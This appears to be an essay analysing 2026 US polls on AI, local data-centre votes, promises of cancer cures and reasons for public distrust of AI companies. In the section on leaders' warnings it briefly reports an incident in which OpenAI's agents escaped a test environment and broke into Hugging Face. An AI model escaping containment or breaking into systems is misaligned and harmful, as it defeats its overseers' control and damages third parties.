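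Promises of cures may persuade people less than news of results. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script written from the viewpoint of technology optimists. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants did not believe many of the script's "miraculous claims" about health and longevity. Engagious was looking for messages in favour of safety rules, so an AI company might have written a more persuasive script. The result doesn't contradict Annenberg's, because people can expect AI to help medical research and still doubt that it will transform their health.

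Calling AI a science may not help companies much either. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than they see climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences.

None of these studies tests the science justification directly. A direct test would divide people at random into four groups:

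- The first would read an article unrelated to AI.
- The second would read about AlphaFold's success in an article that simply calls it "AI".
- The third would read the same article with an added explanation that AlphaFold predicts protein structures and can't do anything else.
- The fourth would read a company's promise that general AI will cure cancer.

Everyone would then say how far they trust AI companies, whether companies should build general AI, how strictly governments should regulate it, and whether they would accept a data centre nearby. If the second group were more favourable than the third, people would be crediting general AI with a narrow program's work because both are called "AI". If the fourth were less favourable than the first, promises of cures would be reducing support for the companies. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance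 of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They should also ask the same people again a month later, since the effect of one article may not last.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. According to the news site Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a small town near Fargo. Burgum had defended the data centre there by citing a cure for cancer, but there is no evidence that his argument decided the vote.

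These votes are a poor measure of what the public thinks of AI. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, while opinions of AI stayed the same. Even among heavy AI users, 60% were opposed. The places that voted also weren't a random sample, since people are more likely to force a vote where they have already organised against a project.

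Most objections to data centres are local. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that higher utility bills were the greatest concern across party lines, while Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) puts more weight on what a data centre might do to community life. A possible cancer cure doesn't answer either objection, because even if everyone might benefit from the cure, the people nearby would still have to live with the data centre.

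Local benefits seem to persuade some people to support data centres. In July 2026 the pollster Cygnal asked 800 likely voters in Texas about a nearby data centre, and support rose from 46% to 55% after they heard about jobs, money for schools and help with bills (Brown, 2026, *Texas Statewide Data Centers*). Polls can differ from each other by more than this nine-point rise. A month later, the Texas Politics Project (2026) found only 30% support for a local data centre among 1,200 registered voters in the state.

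The Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) tested nine arguments for data centres against one another among 1,017 registered voters. The jobs argument won 65% of its match-ups, and the AI arms race argument won 40%.

Mentioning health care may also increase support for data centres. In May 2026, 49% of 1,000 registered voters favoured a data centre in their community and 40% opposed it, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). The question described data centres as powering the internet for telehealth, education and streaming, and did not mention AI. But people can already use telehealth, so support for it is weak evidence that they would accept a data centre for the sake of future cures.

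### Why people distrust AI and its makers

Amodei blames undelivered benefits and decades-old distrust, while some of his critics blame the warnings from him and other AI leaders. The polls allow a rough test of all three explanations.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. That share rose to 52% by the following summer and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

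Since 2023, concern about AI has kept rising only among adults under 30, whose worries include losing jobs. If people were losing patience over promised benefits that haven't arrived, concern should have kept rising among older adults too. Most people also already expect AI to help medical research, yet they remain negative about AI overall.

Amodei can point to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which found that perceived benefits influence people's overall view of AI more than perceived risks do. He can also point to Annenberg's survey, in which 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of non-users, though people who like AI are probably more willing to use it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from about a third to a half, and concern did not fall. A cure for a common cancer might have a much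 larger effect on public opinion than a useful chatbot, but nobody can measure that yet.

**Leaders' warnings.** Gioino compares Amodei with airlines, which learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. The comparison implies that AI leaders' warnings made the public more concerned. The timing is compatible with this, since leading AI executives signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023. But ChatGPT was also spreading rapidly then, and later warnings have not raised concern further.

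Experiments suggest that warnings of AI catastrophe have a limited effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but they remained much more concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against Lennard's argument that such warnings distract people from existing harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective at mobilising them, and jobs and children were the most effective.

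Engagious found that warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, it replaced them with an account of a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The account was much more persuasive than the warnings.

**Older distrust.** In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Many distrust powerful institutions generally. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 64% agreed that America is rigged for the elite. This distrust can't by itself explain the sudden rise in concern, because it was there before, but it could explain why so many people reacted to ChatGPT with suspicion. Amodei may exaggerate how far back distrust of the technology industry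 goes, since Americans in 2018 trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI.

Party politics also affects public confidence. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Confidence in AI companies also fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans, but by less.

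Older distrust fits the evidence better than undelivered cures or leaders' warnings, but all three leave out the reasons people give most often. Among those who rated AI's risks as high in Pew's 2025 survey, only 2% gave distrust of technology companies as their main reason, while 22% said that AI makes people dependent or lazy, or stops them thinking. People don't always know why they hold an opinion. But these answers fit Annenberg's finding that the public expects AI to harm privacy, children and jobs, and a cure for cancer would not remove any of these concerns.
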